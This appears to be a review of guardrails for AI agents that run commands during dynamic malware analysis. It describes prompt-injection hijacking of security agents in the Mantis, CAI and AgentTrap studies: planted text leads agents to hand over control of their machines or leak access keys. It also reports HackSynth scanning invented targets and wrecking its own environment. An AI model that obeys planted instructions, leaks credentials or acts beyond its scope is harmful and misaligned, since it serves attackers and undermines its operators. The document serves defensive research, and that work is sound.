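# Guardrails for AI agents that run commands during dynamic malware analysis

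## How malware is run and watched, and what an AI agent adds

Dynamic malware analysis means running a suspicious program, called the sample, inside a contained machine and recording what it does. The machine, called an analysis sandbox, is disposable and nearly always virtual, and has tools that log the sample's behaviour. Defenders need to know which files the sample changes, which addresses it contacts and what its operators can do through it so they can find the same malware elsewhere and remove it.

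In the last few years researchers have given part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes another. This suits malware analysis, where analysts usually choose what to look at next based on what they just found. However, much of what the model reads comes from the sample, whose author can put any text in it, and the model may act on that text. Human analysts do not have this problem in the same form. A guardrail is any restriction on what the agent may do, whether the lab, the surrounding software, a person or the model itself enforces it.

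### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis examines a program without running it, dynamic analysis examines it as it runs, and hybrid analysis combines the two. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) uses this division in its review of agents for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code.

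Static analysis usually begins with a decompiler such as Ghidra or IDA Pro, which turns machine code back into something close to source code. This is safe because the malware doesn't run, and it can reach branches that a particular run would skip. But the file on disk may not contain the harmful code in readable form. A packed program stores its real code compressed or encrypted, along with a short routine that restores it in memory at start-up. A downloader fetches the harmful code from a server once it is running. In both cases, the decompiler can recover only the code that unpacks or downloads the rest, and the harmful behaviour appears when the program runs.

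Running the sample also leaves gaps. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) examines StealC, a program that steals information from infected computers. A junk byte misaligns the disassembler, so the decompiler misses a call to a routine that compares the current date with a fixed expiry date. In a standard analysis sandbox after that date, StealC quits at this routine before it contacts its operators' server, so the log shows neither the contact nor the theft. The researchers needed both the file and the run to find the hidden call. They removed the junk byte, and the trace of the cut-short run then led them to the call.

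Sui and colleagues also tested four well-known sandboxes with al-khaser, a public collection of 228 checks that a program can use to detect an analysis environment. Seventeen of the checks got past at least one sandbox. That is a small share, but sandbox makers can prepare for a public toolkit in a way they can't for checks that a malware author keeps private.

### An ordinary session

The analyst first restores a snapshot, which is a saved state of the virtual machine from before any sample ran on it. The analyst then starts the recording tools, copies the sample in and runs it. *MARS* (2026), a study that applies fixed rules to language models' claims about malware, observed each sample for 60 seconds. For Windows files, its recording tools were Procmon, which logs process, file and registry activity, and FakeNet-NG, which emulates a network. For Linux files, they were the audit service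 auditd; strace, which logs the requests a program makes to the operating system; and INetSim, which imitates common internet services.

A simulated network of this kind answers the sample's name lookups and page requests without letting any traffic leave the lab. Generic answers are of little use with malware that waits for specific orders from its command-and-control server, the machine its operators use to direct it. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) therefore uses a language model to help build a stand-in server that malware for internet-connected devices can interact with.

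When the log leaves something unclear, such as why a sample quit after four seconds, the analyst attaches a debugger. A debugger pauses a program at chosen points, steps through its instructions and displays its memory; GDB is the common one on Linux. CAPE, an automated analysis sandbox, runs a debugger as part of its analysis. When code matches a pattern the analyst has written, CAPE can skip an instruction or force a function to return, which gets the sample past a check like the one in StealC.

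When the run ends, the analyst copies out the logs, any files the sample created and perhaps a memory dump (a copy of the machine's working memory), then reverts the machine to the snapshot. Reverting removes everything the sample changed on the machine, but the copied records still contain whatever text the sample's author put into them.

It is hard to say how much such a run adds on average. A 60-second window misses any behavior delayed by more than a minute. *MARS* added runtime evidence for only 20 selected cases and warns that the results do not carry over to its full collection.

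### The agent's loop, and where the sample's text enters it

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It first assembles a prompt from the analyst's task, a description of the available tools and any evidence at hand, such as the report of an automated run. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models with multiple-choice questions about malware, shows roughly what such a report contains: the file's name and hash (a fingerprint of its contents), the time of submission, a tree showing which processes started which others, and detailed system logs in a structured format. A model that answers questions about this report makes a single pass over what someone else chose to record, whereas an agent can choose what to record next.

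Suppose the report shows that a sample started one process and then stopped. The model requests the readable strings in the file, and the harness runs an extractor and adds the output to the prompt. The strings include a date. The model requests the decompiled function that uses the date and, after reading it, proposes a second run with the machine's clock set back. The harness restores the snapshot, runs the sample and adds the new log to the prompt. The loop ends when the model writes its report or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, calls this loop the observe-reason-act cycle.

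Some evidence suggests that repeated runs help. Sui and colleagues built ABLE, a system in which a model reads the trace of a run that ended early and writes a CAPE rule to get past the stopping point. A checker repairs or rejects malformed rules, CAPE runs the sample again, and the model receives the result. ABLE succeeded on 79% of 334 real samples, and 29.5% of those successes took more than one round. The researchers counted a success when the rule matched and the program ran further than before, which is a less demanding standard than exposing everything the sample can do.

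Malware often uses strict time limits to defeat observation. Radey and colleagues expect agents to have more trouble with these limits than people do, because a model's thinking time is long and variable. An analyst who doesn't know that a limit expired may misinterpret what the program did next.

Every pass through the loop adds material to the prompt, and in all 100 papers that Nie and colleagues surveyed, some of that material goes in directly. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists strings, symbols, decompiler output, logs, metadata, tool summaries, reports and saved notes among the things a hostile program can shape. In a dynamic session, the sample can also influence the prompt through the data it prints, sends and decrypts.

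| Material that reaches the prompt | What makes the record | What the sample's author can choose |
|---|---|---|
| File names and metadata | Operating system, sandbox report | The name, version details, labels of sections in the file |
| Strings and symbols | String extractor, decompiler | Any readable text in the program, including function names |
| Console output | Harness | Everything the sample prints |
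| Logs | Procmon, strace, CAPE | Names of files, processes and registry keys, and the arguments of commands |
| Network replies | Network monitor | What the sample sends, and what a live server under the author's control sends back |
| Memory dumps | Debugger, analysis sandbox | Text that the sample decrypts or writes while running |

If an agent saves a summary of one session in its notes and reads it in the next, text from the sample can reappear as if the agent had written it, without its original label.

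The two right-hand columns follow Santos-Grueiro's distinction between the origin of a record and the origin of its payload. If a trustworthy tracer records that the sample created a file, that event is good evidence of behaviour. But the file's name, which appears in the same log line, is still the attacker's text and has no authority over the analysis. Accurate tools don't protect against this, because a correct log line can still contain an instruction.

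### Prompt injection and four kinds of harm

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one run of text. The harness can label some of that text as data, but the language model still has to interpret the label, and Santos-Grueiro's threat model does not rely on it to ignore what the attacker wrote. In one of his examples, a string inside a program is written as an analyst's note that describes the program as a harmless file parser and recommends skipping the network checks. An agent can safely quote the string in its report as long as it still carries out the checks, but if it skips them because of the note, it has followed the attacker's instruction. Security firms have reported real malware containing text aimed at AI analysts.

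In that example, the agent would probably finish its work but call a malicious program benign or assign it to the wrong family. This can happen even if the text contains no command. If a string extractor and a decompiler both display the same planted phrase, a model may count it as two independent findings. The harm comes only after the analysis, when someone relies on the report and lets the program through.

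An aborted analysis leaves the analyst with too little evidence. The agent may stop early or skip the step that mattered, or the model may decline to continue. The agent may also never finish. Radey and colleagues warn that malware could in future keep an agent occupied with an endless chain of tool calls, but they know of no example. A run that visibly fails wastes time, but a person can repeat it, so it is less serious than an incomplete run that produces an ordinary-looking report.

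A harmful command is one that the agent runs because the sample's author wanted it run. The sample can already execute code inside the detonation machine, where it is run, so a command from the agent there may gain the attacker little. The danger grows when the agent can do things the sample can't, such as use higher privileges, switch off a monitor, or access other machines. Radey and colleagues note that reverse-engineering tools often need root-level access (full control of a system), and that the agents they reviewed could commonly run any command the model wrote.

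An agent can leak data without running a destructive command. It may hold access keys, confidential samples from other clients or notes on an open investigation, and it can send these out in an ordinary-looking request to an outside service. AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection covered in a survey by Nie and colleagues, includes data theft among its adversarial tasks.

When an injection makes the agent issue a harmful command or leak data, the agent is acting for the attacker, which is called hijacking. A wrong verdict or an aborted analysis spoils the work but gives the attacker no control over any machine. Strict limits on the agent's commands can contain a hijacking without making the report any more accurate.

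### Two sandboxes

Security writers use the word sandbox for two boundaries that do separate jobs. The analysis sandbox holds the sample. The agent sandbox is the boundary around the agent's own commands, and it determines which files, processes and network addresses those commands can reach. A laboratory can have an excellent analysis sandbox and no agent sandbox, for instance when the agent runs on an analyst's everyday computer and sends samples to a well-isolated virtual machine. A simple layout keeps three places apart:

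- The host is the physical computer. It runs the virtual machines, stores the clean snapshots and controls the connections between them.
- The agent machine contains the harness, the static-analysis tools, the case notes and any credentials the agent needs.
- The detonation machine contains the sample and the monitors, and the host reverts it after each run.

The agent machine sends requests to the detonation machine and gets records back. Those records include text from the sample, which the harness collects and delivers to the model as part of its normal work. The agent can therefore act on the attacker's text even if the sample never escapes the virtual machine and the analysis sandbox works as its designers intended.

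*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) uses a similar layout. The agent works in a container, a lightweight form of isolation, and reaches the model through a gateway on the host. Its test programs run with standard user rights on a target virtual machine, and a second virtual machine runs the debugger. Both virtual machines start from disposable copies of one image and have no external network access. The debugger accepts only inspection commands, and a separate program that the agent cannot access logs every system crash, whether or not the agent reports it. The same separation of machines applies to malware analysis, although there the program in the target is hostile from the start, while the benchmark's agents write the dangerous programs themselves to find flaws in Windows.

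As the gateway shows, an agent can rarely be completely isolated. Unlike a detonation machine, which can work offline, an agent machine needs an internet connection unless the model runs locally, because each turn of the loop sends the growing prompt to a provider. In practice, its isolation depends on how tightly that connection is restricted.

### MCP, and how agents combine tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software. The AI company Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) divides an MCP exchange into three phases. First, the user registers a server, which is a small program that offers tools, and the agent's software reads each tool's name, description and list of parameters. Second, during a task, the model selects a tool and supplies the parameters.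 Third, the server runs the tool and returns a free-form result.

That free-form result can carry text from the sample. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) observes that hosts may place tool output back into the model's context, and treats the point where tool execution, external input and model-visible output meet as a security boundary. The protocol standardises how the parts communicate, but not how much a tool can do. One server might offer a single function that returns decompiled code, while another offers a full command line. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the specification itself warns that "tools represent arbitrary code execution", and a server on the user's own computer runs with that user's permissions. The same study cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which found that tools that change something in the world, rather than read or reason, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between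 November 2024 and February 2026.

MCP is attractive for malware work because it lets one agent call static and dynamic tools in the same way. *DebugHarness* (2026) uses it to connect a model to GDB, though for repairing faulty programs. *LOHRE* (2026) recovers the types of data in compiled programs, using a static server and a dynamic one. The static server returns disassembled and decompiled code, from which the model forms a hypothesis about a piece of data. The dynamic server tests the hypothesis by emulating the relevant function, along with the functions it calls, twice from the same starting state. It replaces calls to outside software with substitutes and keeps the two runs from affecting each other.

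The surveys describe this combination as a common and promising design. Every agent that Radey and colleagues found doing dynamic analysis also read the code of the programs it ran. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) gives the rationale that program analysis supplies exact facts about structure and execution, while the model interprets them. Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 19 gave the agent a shell, a command line that can run almost any program. Execution sandboxes appear in 17, network traffic analysers in 9 and debuggers in 4.

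Only two of the survey's 100 papers deal with malware, and one is about evading detectors of Android malware. The other presents MAD-Agent, the only system in the survey that analyses malware behaviour, which uses MCP to connect static analysis, a dynamic sandbox and threat intelligence (records of known attackers and their tools). Seventy of the papers report no test of whether the agent stays within bounds or withstands an adversary. Much of what researchers know about guardrails for malware-analysis agents therefore comes from neighbouring work such as software development and penetration testing (authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses). Agents in those fields use many of the same tools, but a malware agent should expect hostile text in every sample, while a coding agent encounters it only occasionally.

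## HackSynth and EnIGMA+: research agents that run any command

In their April 2026 review, Radey and colleagues read source code as well as papers and found that agents can commonly run any command the model writes. They cite three codebases for this finding: HackSynth, a penetration-testing agent; EnIGMA+, an agent for security puzzles; and SWE-agent, which works on ordinary software. None of the three is a malware-analysis tool. Three is also a small basis for "commonly", and two of them are related, since EnIGMA+ extends EnIGMA, which was built on SWE-agent. Still, the developers of HackSynth and EnIGMA+ confirm in their own papers that their agents can run any command, so the finding about those two is not in doubt.

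The review proposes that researchers build guardrails for dynamic analysis, and also a program that takes control of the host by exploiting the missing restrictions. Radey and colleagues discuss only the attack in detail. They argue that a program under analysis is a strong adversary because it runs while the agent studies it and can adjust its behaviour in real time. They don't design a guardrail, but they remark that agents combining static and dynamic analysis lack "voting infrastructure" (presumably several agents that must agree) and safety checks that could stop an agent from running a program. They did no experiments, so it is unknown how well either idea would work.

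### HackSynth

*HackSynth* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2024) describes an agent with two language-model modules, a planner and a summarizer. The planner writes one command for the Bash shell, and the harness runs it in a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The harness passes only the first 250 or 500 characters of the output, depending on the benchmark, to the summarizer, which uses them to update a running summary of the session. The planner reads this summary and writes the next command. In the main experiments, the loop stopped after 20 rounds if the agent had not solved the task.

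Nothing in the loop checks whether a command is safe. Instead, the container separates commands from the host, and a firewall lets them contact only the designated target. Muzsai and colleagues found it hard to decide where to put the firewall rules, because an agent that gains enough privileges can change rules inside the container, while rules outside it make the system harder to install on other computers. They put the rules inside the container and had the harness restore them before every command. They acknowledge that an agent could still get around the rules.

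HackSynth needed these limits even though nobody was attacking it. It sometimes lost track of the target's address and scanned addresses it had invented. The results went into the summary, and the agent directed later commands at the false target. It once unpacked large archives until the container ran out of memory and crashed. It also changed environment variables and the paths of some programs. At a temperature of 2, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the agent always made its environment unusable before completing 100 challenges. The choice of model also affected which commands the agent ran. With Qwen2-72B, the most frequent was sudo, which requests administrator rights and made up 19% of the total.

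### EnIGMA+ and the command that accepts anything

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EnIGMA+ to test models on capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver looks for a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or website. The same group then used EnIGMA+ in CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 such challenges for training agents (*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, 2025). The challenges run in Docker containers, and the agent has at most 40 turns for each.

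For dynamic analysis, EnIGMA+ gives the model a few commands for the debugger GDB that start a program, set a breakpoint, continue execution, step through instructions and end the session. Another command, debug_exec, accepts any GDB command. A similar group of commands connects to remote servers and also includes one that accepts arbitrary commands.

If the harness offered only the five specific debugger commands and let the start command open only the sample, a hijacked agent could run the sample, pause it at misleading places or give up early. It could spoil the analysis but do little else. Including debug_exec removes this limit, because GDB can change a program's memory and start other programs. One entry that permits nearly everything makes the whole list useless as a restriction, however narrow the other entries are. Such an entry can be hard to spot. For example, Python may look harmless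 on a list of approved programs, but it lets the model run any code it writes.

The specific commands still serve their purpose, which was to extend what the agent could do. Muzsai and colleagues explain that EnIGMA's developers added them because their agent had no interactive terminal, which a debugger normally needs. Removing debug_exec from EnIGMA+ would change little, because Zhuo and colleagues also give the agent an ordinary Bash terminal.

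### What the open shell gains

The developers leave the shell open mainly because they can't predict what a task will require. Muzsai and colleagues criticise an earlier agent, AutoAttacker, for working only through Metasploit, a framework of ready-made attacks, because this limits it in some situations. Their own agent often found solutions that a designer would probably not have put on a list of permitted commands. In one challenge it had to repair a faulty Python script. It first tried a text editor, which doesn't work without an interactive terminal, and then fixed the errors with autopep8, a program for tidying the layout of code. In the next similar challenge, it edited the faulty lines with sed, which changes text by rule.

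The range of commands HackSynth used depended on the task. On challenges from OverTheWire, a training site where players log in to remote machines, two programs made up over 90% of the commands for most models, so a very short allowlist would have covered nearly all of them. On challenges from PicoCTF, an educational platform with more varied puzzles, Llama-3.1-70B's three most common commands, one of which was Python, made up only 38% of its total. Malware analysis is probably closer to PicoCTF, since samples differ and their authors try to be unpredictable, but nobody has counted the commands it uses.

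An agent can also use the open shell to install software. When Zhuo and colleagues generated training sessions for *Cyber-Zero*, they prompted the model not to assume that every tool was present and to install what was missing. An agent that can do this can use tools its designers didn't think of, but it needs access to an outside source of software, which many malware labs wouldn't allow.

HackSynth and EnIGMA+ solved a fair share of their test challenges, but fewer than half. In results from December 2024, HackSynth solved 41 of 120 PicoCTF challenges and 32 of 80 from OverTheWire with GPT-4o, the best of the models tested. In August 2025, Zhuo and colleagues tested models in EnIGMA+ on 323 tasks from three benchmarks. The best model they trained with CTF-Dojo solved 31.9%, up from 22.0% before training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 39.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

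| Benchmark | Level | Tasks | Solved by the best CTF-Dojo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 10.4% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 17.5% |

The agent failed more than four in five tasks on the harder benchmarks, where flexibility should matter most. More importantly, these figures can't show what the open shell contributed, because every agent had it. The experiments varied the model, its settings, its training data and the number of attempts. Measuring the shell's contribution would require running the same model on the same tasks with a restricted set of commands. The case for the open shell therefore rests on examples like the repaired script, which are persuasive about the need for variety but don't show how many more tasks the agents would fail without it.

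### PentestGPT and the person at the keyboard

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an older design in which a person carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. The design divides the model's work among three modules. One keeps a tree of finished and remaining tasks, one turns the next task into exact steps, and one condenses tool output and web pages. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly, and it solved 4 of 10 live challenges on the training site HackTheBox.

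Radey and colleagues say that people in such systems can check whether a command is feasible and safe before running it, though this slows the work. But they also describe the person in PentestGPT as solely an executor who strictly follows the model's suggestions. Such a person would probably run a planted command too, unless it looked strange enough to make them stop. Deng and colleagues tested how well the system broke into machines, and their success figures don't measure how often a person would catch a bad command. PentestGPT gives a person the chance to check commands, which HackSynth does not, but whether they catch a bad one depends on what they have been asked to do and know how to recognise.

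Researchers have mostly moved away from this arrangement. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes a shift from early assistants that suggested next steps to agents that carry out whole attacks. The results don't clearly show that removing the person improves success:

- *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that its fully automated system succeeded in 84.29% of attempts against seven vulnerable services, compared with 18.57% for PentestGPT. But the new system also corrects invented commands and has a better memory for earlier steps, so the difference can't be put down to autonomy alone.
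- Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, compared an autonomous agent with a person using ChatGPT by hand, both based on GPT-4o. Each approach completed 15–25% of the sub-tasks on three machines, with the agent slightly ahead. The agent cost $96.20 across all experiments, while a month's ChatGPT subscription cost $20.
- *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark called AutoPenBench as evidence that agents work more efficiently with a person's help.

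There is better evidence that autonomous agents save labour than that they solve more tasks. Saving labour matters in malware analysis, where a lab may have far more samples than analysts.

### What a takeover would require

Radey and colleagues conjecture that an attacker might be able to build a program that fools the model into running harmful code, but they did not build such a program or attack any agent. They support the conjecture with earlier work in which researchers tricked other kinds of agents into running harmful code, including the Mantis experiments on penetration-testing agents. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) has since treated instructions placed in executable files as a real weakness of reverse-engineering agents and studied how to detect the hidden instructions.

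A program can take over an agent in this way only if the model reads the planted text, the model follows it, the harness executes the resulting command, and the command reaches something of value. The probability of a harmful takeover is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. A guardrail that reduces any one of them to zero prevents the takeover.

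The model is likely, but not certain, to read text in the file, since all the agents in the review decompile programs and that text can reach the model. Muzsai and colleagues set HackSynth's output limit at 250 or 500 characters to improve the summaries. The limit discards much of a long output, but a short instruction would fit.

Whether the model obeys a planted instruction depends on the model and the wording, and the review has no measurements of either effect. HackSynth's summarizer might drop the instruction as irrelevant, or it might rewrite it as part of the agent's own account, which the planner has more reason to trust. The invented addresses show that a mistake can pass through the summary and direct later commands. Long sessions also give an attacker more chances. If, for illustration, the model had an independent 1% chance of obeying on each of 40 turns, the chance that it would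 obey at least once would be about 33%, so a low rate per turn may not be reassuring.

The review's reading of the code does establish the execution condition. HackSynth's harness runs the commands its planner writes, so the main remaining obstacle is an error in the command. In the PicoCTF runs, between 0.2% and 8.9% of commands contained errors, depending on the model. The probability of execution is therefore close to one with an open shell, whereas in PentestGPT it depends on the person using it.

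The conjecture is weakest on the value of an attack, at least for these agents as their developers used them. The containers hold a puzzle and some tools, so an attacker would gain little by taking one over. The program under study also runs in the same container as the agent's commands. As in a detonation machine, hijacking the agent therefore adds little to what the program can already do, unless the agent has higher privileges than the program or has read the program's text but not yet run it. Radey and colleagues suggest that an attack could aim to control the host, but this would also require a way out of the container, which they don't demonstrate.

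A malware lab could have much more to lose if it gave its agent an open shell on a separate agent machine that held case notes and access keys. The lab can't keep the sample's text from the model without giving up much of the analysis, and it has limited control over which instructions the model follows. It has more control over which commands the harness executes and what those commands can reach. For example, it could replace the shell with a list of allowed actions.

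## Mantis and CAI: security agents hijacked by the machine they examined

Two groups of researchers have hijacked penetration-testing agents from the machines the agents were examining. Radey and colleagues treat the earlier experiment, Mantis, as evidence about dynamic analysis, which is a generous reading because its agents probed servers over a network and didn't analyse programs. But the agents had an open shell, as HackSynth did, and this time an adversary had written some of the text the model read.

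### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, which uses prompt injection to defend servers against AI agents that break into computers. The defender doesn't know which model the attacker uses or which flaw in the server the agent will exploit, so Mantis runs decoys, such as a file server that lets anyone log in, beside the real services. It adds the injected text to a decoy's reply only after the agent has broken into that decoy, because innocent visitors rarely get that far and the researchers found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress towards their goal. The text doesn't show up on an ordinary screen, so a person watching the session would probably miss it.

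The planted text is used in one of two ways. In a counterstrike, it gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender remote control of the attacker's machine, which is a complete hijacking. In a tarpit, it sends the agent into an endless fake file system, and the attacker pays for every step the model takes there. None of the agents gave up the search once inside. Radey and colleagues knew of no malware that could keep an agent busy indefinitely, but the tarpit kept a different kind of agent busy for as long as the tests allowed.

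Pasquini and colleagues tested the three attacking agents whose code they could obtain: PentestGPT, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. PentestGPT normally relies on a person to carry out its suggestions, so they used a second model to turn the suggestions into commands and run them. The main tests ran all three agents with GPT-4o and two of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. The targets were three of the easiest machines on HackTheBox, chosen so that Mantis would not be credited with stopping agents that would have failed anyway. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on 60% to 100% of attempts.

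The main Mantis results cover 450 attacks, with each combination of agent, model, machine, decoy and aim run 10 times. The defender won only if the agent failed to capture the flag and did what the planted text asked. The defender won about 95.4% of runs, and the agents captured the flag in fewer than 3%. In the counterstrike runs, which matter most for hijacking, the agent handed over control of its machine in 148 of 150 runs with the file-server decoy and in about 90% with a fake login page. In further tests, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both used with PentestGPT, did what the text asked in at least 8 of every 10 runs.

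HackSynth left open whether a summary or a limit on output length would remove a planted instruction, and the differences between the agents help answer this. AutoPenAgent summarises earlier results before the main model sees them, yet the file-server counterstrike worked on it in all 60 runs. HackingBuddyGPT cuts off its prompt at a fixed length, and the same attack worked in 28 of 30 runs. Both features made the tarpit cheaper for the attacker, but neither gave much protection against a hijack.

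When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent couldn't break into the fake login page, moved on to another service and never received the text. Of the four conditions for a hijack, the model reading the text was therefore the one most often unmet. Models sometimes rejected an openly malicious command, but the researchers found a less conspicuous form that worked more reliably. The agent was no more careful with harder targets. On two harder machines, PentestGPT with GPT-4o failed to break in even without Mantis, and with Mantis running it still fell for the decoy every time.

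The experiment had no runs with decoys but without planted text. This weakens the claim that the planted text protected the server, because the decoys alone may have distracted the agents. It hardly affects the hijacking result, since without the text an agent would have had little reason to give the defender control of its machine. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of planted credentials, observes that few studies compare deception of AI agents with an equally hardened system that has no deception.

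Pasquini and colleagues also mention that an attacker who knows about Mantis can tell the agent to avoid its decoys or filter out its standard phrases, and that running the agent in a strict sandbox leaves little for the counterstrike to take over.

### CAI

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied the same weakness in an agent that works for a legitimate tester. They examined CAI, an open-source framework for building security agents. It was capable for its time; *CAI* (2025) reports that it ranked first among the AI teams, and in the top 20 overall, in a hacking contest between AI and human teams. Rynning discovered and reported the weakness. Mayoral-Vilches is one of CAI's developers, so the results on its defences come from people with a stake in the product.

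The researchers set up a web server with a planted instruction on its page and asked CAI to examine it. The agent's first request returned an ordinary reply. The agent then fetched the page, mistook the planted command for evidence of a security flaw and prepared to run it, all within 20 seconds of first contact. CAI's harness had labelled the page as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label made the model trust the page more, but they didn't test this by removing the label.

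This demonstration shows what the agent decided to do but not a completed takeover, because the researchers intercepted the command before it ran. In another demonstration, the agent did send the server a list of its environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read), including an access key.

They wrote 14 variants of the attack and tried each 10 times. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. Success rates for the seven categories of attack ranged from 70% to 100%. The paper also claims an overall success rate of 100%, but this counts a variant as successful if it worked at least once.

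The 91.4% is hard to interpret because Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning don't name the model and describe the starting point inconsistently. Without the model's name, nobody can tell how a newer model compares. They refer to unprotected systems in the results, but write earlier that every variant succeeded against CAI with its existing guardrails switched on. If the earlier passage is right, the figure measures the failure of a first set of defences.

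They then built a defence with four layers:

1. A container separates the agent's commands from the host, limits the resources and network addresses they can use, and resets after each session.
2. A filter inspects web replies before the model reads them. It returns an error when it finds a known injection pattern, and it labels all outside content as data.
3. A check on new files stops the agent from writing scripts that match a known pattern for running concealed commands.
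4. A last group of checks covers both input and output. The input checks combine pattern matching with analysis by an AI model, and the output checks block certain commands before they run.

With the guardrails on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The defence added 12.3 milliseconds of delay on average and raised processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%.

### Which layer stopped the attacks

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report no results for the layers one at a time, so the evidence about which layer was responsible is indirect. It probably wasn't the container, because the container limits what a command can reach but doesn't stop the agent from obeying the planted text and running the command inside it. The researchers also caution that a flaw in the container software could let an attacker out.

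Labelling is also an unlikely explanation, because CAI was already labelling outside content when the attacks succeeded. The AI model's analysis can't have contributed much either. A language model usually needs at least a few hundred milliseconds to answer, so an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds suggests that this check rarely ran. That leaves pattern matching in ordinary code, in the web filter, the file check or the command check. The command check is a simple form of tool authorization, since software outside the model decides whether a requested action may run.

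If pattern matching blocked the attacks, the score of zero is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. The researchers wrote attacks that succeeded against CAI, wrote filters for the patterns in those attacks, and then tested the filters on the same 14 variants. They don't report any attacks written to get past the new filters. Even if the 14 variants were a random sample of what attackers might write, blocking all 14 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 19% of other variants getting through. Real attackers would do better than random, since they can keep revising an attack until it works. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning accept part of this point, calling the protection fragile and predicting that new model capabilities will open new ways around it.

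An experiment on a different task shows how much adaptation can matter. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's prompt, revising its injections over hundreds of rounds based on the model's responses. Over more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's answers before the user received them, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

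This result supports checks outside the model, which CAI has in its second, third and fourth layers. But the successful filter had an easier task than CAI's. It protected a few specific secrets, so it could presumably check for those directly. A shell offers countless ways to do the same damage, and no filter can list them all.

### Newer models and agents

Both experiments are old by the standards of the field, so their success rates of 95.4% and 91.4% may overstate the risk with current agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models and harnesses behind automated attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist prompt injection. The studies from 2026 use different agents and attacks, so they don't provide an updated percentage, but they show that hijacking is still possible.

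The clearest case is in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*. An attacker plants text in an open-source software library, a user asks a coding agent to check the library for security problems, and the agent runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers, Milanov and Khlaaf, used standard installations in an autonomous mode in which the agent approves its own commands. This proof of concept shows that the attack can succeed, but not how often it would.

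*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight penetration-testing agents on a web application that had both a real flaw and a decoy. The decoy adapts its replies to what the agent does and tries to get the agent to fetch an access key from its own environment and send it to the decoy, much as CAI did. Whether an agent resisted depended on whether the model recognised the request as a trick and whether the harness kept keys out of the environment where the agent's commands ran. The second factor is more useful to a lab, because a lab can control where it keeps its keys but can't be sure that a model will recognise a trick.

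Telling the model what to expect also seems to help. In *Rouxii* (2026), a penetration-testing agent correctly identified decoy systems 19% of the time, and 97% of the time once its prompt included a list of telltale signs, with the models and procedure unchanged. This supports the warning by Pasquini and colleagues that informed attackers could adapt to Mantis. But the 97% measures only how often the agent recognised decoys, and an agent that recognises a decoy might still obey an instruction it meets somewhere else.

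Defenders have also used planted text more simply, to stop an attacking agent without gaining control of it. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) describes tests by the security company Tracebit in which text stored beside passwords and keys often made attacking agents stop altogether by triggering the model's safety refusals.

### From penetration testing to malware analysis

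The models' behavior is the result that applies most directly to malware analysis. In both experiments, a model with shell access read an adversary's text during its normal work and acted on it. The CAI agent did so because the text resembled the kind of finding it was looking for. A malware-analysis agent could make the same mistake. Its job includes looking for concealed commands and running unfamiliar code, so an instruction to run something may not seem out of place.

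The biggest difference between these experiments and an isolated malware lab is the network. A penetration-testing agent has to be able to reach its target, and in both experiments the target belonged to the hijacker. A firewall like HackSynth's, which permits traffic only to the target, would probably have let the hijacker's connection through. In an isolated malware lab, the same command would reach only a simulated network and fail. The hijacked agent could still delete records, corrupt its notes, write a false report or use any outside connection the agent machine has.

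A malware author also gets less feedback than a Mantis decoy does. The decoy receives every request the agent sends to it, so it can wait for the right moment to show its text and repeat it later. The malware author has to write the text in advance and, if the lab is isolated, never learns how the agent responded. A running sample can adapt, but it can't read the model's replies, and it can detect the agent's actions only when they affect the machine it is running on. If the lab lets the sample contact its real command-and-control server, however, the operators can watch and respond, which makes the situation much more like Mantis.

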